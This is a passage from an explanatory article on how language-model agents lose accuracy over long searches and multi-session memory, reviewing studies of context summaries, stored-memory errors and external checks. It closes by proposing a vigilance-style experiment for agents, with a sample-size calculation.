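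An agent that stops searching when it could continue resembles a person who withdraws effort, but here changing the text was enough to make the agent persist. The agent with summaries made more than twice as many tool calls, so its improvement does not show that each search became more accurate. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues let the agent with a full history make up to eight attempts at each question, and the others up to four. With similar numbers of tool calls, the best context management still did better than a full history on BrowseComp and a related test. On a third test, where agents gave up less often, a full history did as well or better.

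The best method also depends on the model. Giving parts of the search to other agents worked best for Qwen but was the least effective of the seven methods for GLM-4.7. Zeng and colleagues found that the leading proprietary models generally gained more from context management than open models did.

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents SLIM, a search system that replaces the agent's whole history with a summary every 50 turns. Using OpenAI's o3 model (2025), SLIM answered 56% of 300 BrowseComp questions correctly, while the best competing open-source system scored 48% at a similar cost. SLIM also shows the agent short search results and lets it choose which pages to open, so the summaries may explain only part of the gain.

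Yen and colleagues isolated the value of the summary in a separate comparison using GLM-4.7 Flash, in which they either summarised the history every 50 turns or discarded it completely.

| Test | Correct or average score with summary | With history discarded | Average tool calls with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 17.3 | 14.0 | 52 |
| DeepSearchQA | 20.7 | 14.3 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.7 | 14.7 | 20 |
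| GAIA | 49.5 | 50.5 | 26 |
| HealthBench Hard | 13.7 | 14.5 | 5 |

The summary helped on the two tests with the longest runs. On the other three, most runs probably ended before turn 50, when the two methods were still identical, so the small differences are likely due to chance. The BrowseComp difference could also be due to chance, since it is ten questions out of 300. The larger gap on DeepSearchQA is better evidence that an agent needs some record of its earlier work.

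An agent that uses summaries can still fail at a long search. In 70% of the runs where SLIM failed on BrowseComp with o3, the agent had retrieved text containing the correct answer. It may not have recognised the answer, or a later summary may have left it out.

### Memory that carries over between sessions

Many agents save information outside the context to use in later sessions. A new session starts with a fresh context but the same stored memory, including any mistakes in it.

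*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a test called AgingBench. Agents kept track of facts such as budgets, diets and project decisions over 50 sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens of conversation. Some facts changed, and others closely resembled facts about different people or projects. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. The table shows results for four kinds of memory used with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model.

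| Memory | Facts missing by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| A running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| A memory that the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Keeping everything prevented facts from disappearing but made the right fact harder to find among similar ones. Consolidation kept track of changes but lost almost every fact that had stayed the same. Notes worked well for GPT-6 Luna, but the much older GPT-4o-mini lost 76% of facts with the same method.

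To find the source of an error, Zhu and colleagues first let the agent use its memory normally. They then gave it the relevant stored items, and finally the relevant parts of the original conversations. If accuracy were 60%, 75% and 95% in these three conditions, faulty retrieval would account for 15 points of the loss and faulty storage for 20. The remaining 5 points would be errors the agent made despite having the right information.

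Neither a fresh context nor a different model repairs faulty storage. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30, memories that the model rewrote sometimes lost more facts, even when the new model was stronger overall. A colleague's inaccurate log would likewise mislead a rested radar operator.

These results may be optimistic, because most of the questions named the fact the agent had to recall. Agents did worse when a request depended on a fact indirectly, such as when they were asked to draft an email to "my gym".

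### Checks from outside

An external check is another way to keep errors from affecting later steps. Wang and colleagues report that errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Information already in the record might therefore have been enough to prevent about 63% of failures. That is probably an upper limit, because evidence is easier to recognise once the error is known.

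A program can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the agent wrote something the harness could not read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks got longer. The program can detect such an error immediately and ask for a new action.

Another approach is to run the agent several times and compare the answers. Xia and colleagues had agents attempt each question eight times and chose the most common answer. Excluding runs that gave up or expressed doubt before choosing raised average accuracy from 65% to 69% for Qwen and from 64% to 67% for GLM-4.7. But Sinha and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer hardly increased the number of steps models could complete in the running sum.

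These methods improve the final answer but do not necessarily make later steps more accurate. If self-conditioning is the problem, a check should work better when it replaces a wrong answer in the record than when it leaves the answer there and adds a note that it is wrong. Gumaan's experiments with very small models support this. Removing a failed tool call reduced repetition, but telling the model not to repeat the call did not help.

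### A clock test for an agent

None of these experiments separates all the possible causes of an agent's decline. A version of Mackworth's clock test could do so by giving the agent thousands of equally difficult judgements.

Each event would be a row of ten sensor readings. The readings would average 50 for an ordinary event and 60 for a target, and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 10. The agent would reply "signal" or "clear" without using a calculator or writing code. Because the averages of ten readings overlap, even a perfect observer would make mistakes and have a d′ of about 3.2:

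d′ = (60 − 50) × √10 / 10 ≈ 3.2

The experimenters could adjust the averages until the agent began with about 85% hits and 5% false alarms, so that even a very capable model would have room to get worse or better. A few obvious targets, averaging 100, would help detect lapses. Any reply other than the two allowed words would count as a failure to respond.

The experimenters would vary four things independently:

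1. **Events judged.** The harness would keep only the latest 500 events in context. An agent at event 5,000 would then have done ten times as much work as one at event 500, with a context of the same length.
2. **Context length.** With about 50 tokens per event, the history would take up 25,000 tokens. Adding 350 tokens of irrelevant text to each event would increase this to 200,000.
3. **Past errors.** The experimenters would rewrite the answers in the history so that 0%, 2% or 8% were wrong.
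4. **Target rate.** Targets would make up 5% or 20% of the events in the history.

The wrong answers should include equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Otherwise, changing the number of errors would also change how often the word "signal" appears, and the agent might imitate that frequency.

The experimenters would also save ordinary runs at event 500 and make several copies of each. One copy would continue immediately, and another would continue after 24 hours with its text unchanged. A third would continue immediately with all its earlier answers corrected. A fourth would start again with only the instructions, which contain everything needed to judge the next event.

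The experimenters would have each copy judge one new event, then discard that copy and make another, so that one test answer could not affect the next. They could also use any convenient mix of targets and ordinary events, whatever the target rate in the history.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| d′ is lower at event 5,000 than at event 500, although the contexts match in length, errors and target rate | An effect of work that the text does not explain |
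| d′ recovers after 24 hours with the same text | Something like human fatigue and rest |
| d′ is lower with a longer context, even when every earlier answer is correct | A context-length effect |
| d′ falls as the share of past errors rises, and recovers when the answers are corrected | Self-conditioning |
| c is higher when targets are rarer in the history, while d′ stays the same | Caution that depends on the target rate, as in people |
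| The agent misses more obvious targets or more often fails to respond | Lapses |
| Accuracy per event stays constant, but long runs are less often free of errors | Compounding alone |

If the fixed-weights argument is right, neither of the first two results will occur. If either does, the experimenters should first look for a hidden change in the text or the model. Several of the other results could occur together, because a long context might reduce sensitivity while rare targets increase caution.

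The number of targets needed depends on how precisely the experimenters want to measure d′. Its variance is approximately:

Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [S × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N × φ(z(F))²]

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, S and N are the numbers of targets and ordinary events, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With 85% hits and 5% false alarms, this comes to 2.34/S + 4.47/N.

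A fall of 0.3 in d′ would be worth detecting. If the criterion (c) stayed the same, this fall would lower hits from 85% to about 81% and raise false alarms from 5% to about 7%. Each condition needs about 800 targets and 1,600 ordinary events for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The same sample could detect a shift of 0.15 in c.

These numbers hold only if the answers are independent. Copies of the same run share a history, so their answers may be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.05, each condition needs about 1,400 targets and 2,800 ordinary events, spread across 140 saved runs. Two obvious targets per run would be enough to detect a rise in missed obvious targets from 2% to 8%. For comparison, each student in Robison's first experiment saw only 15 targets per block, but the 293 students without feedback saw about 4,400 per block in total.

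The 24-hour comparison needs fewer runs because both copies share the same history. With 800 targets and 1,600 ordinary events, the experimenters could measure the effect of the delay on d′ to within about 0.2. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities for "signal" and "clear", they could compare these directly and detect a very small effect.
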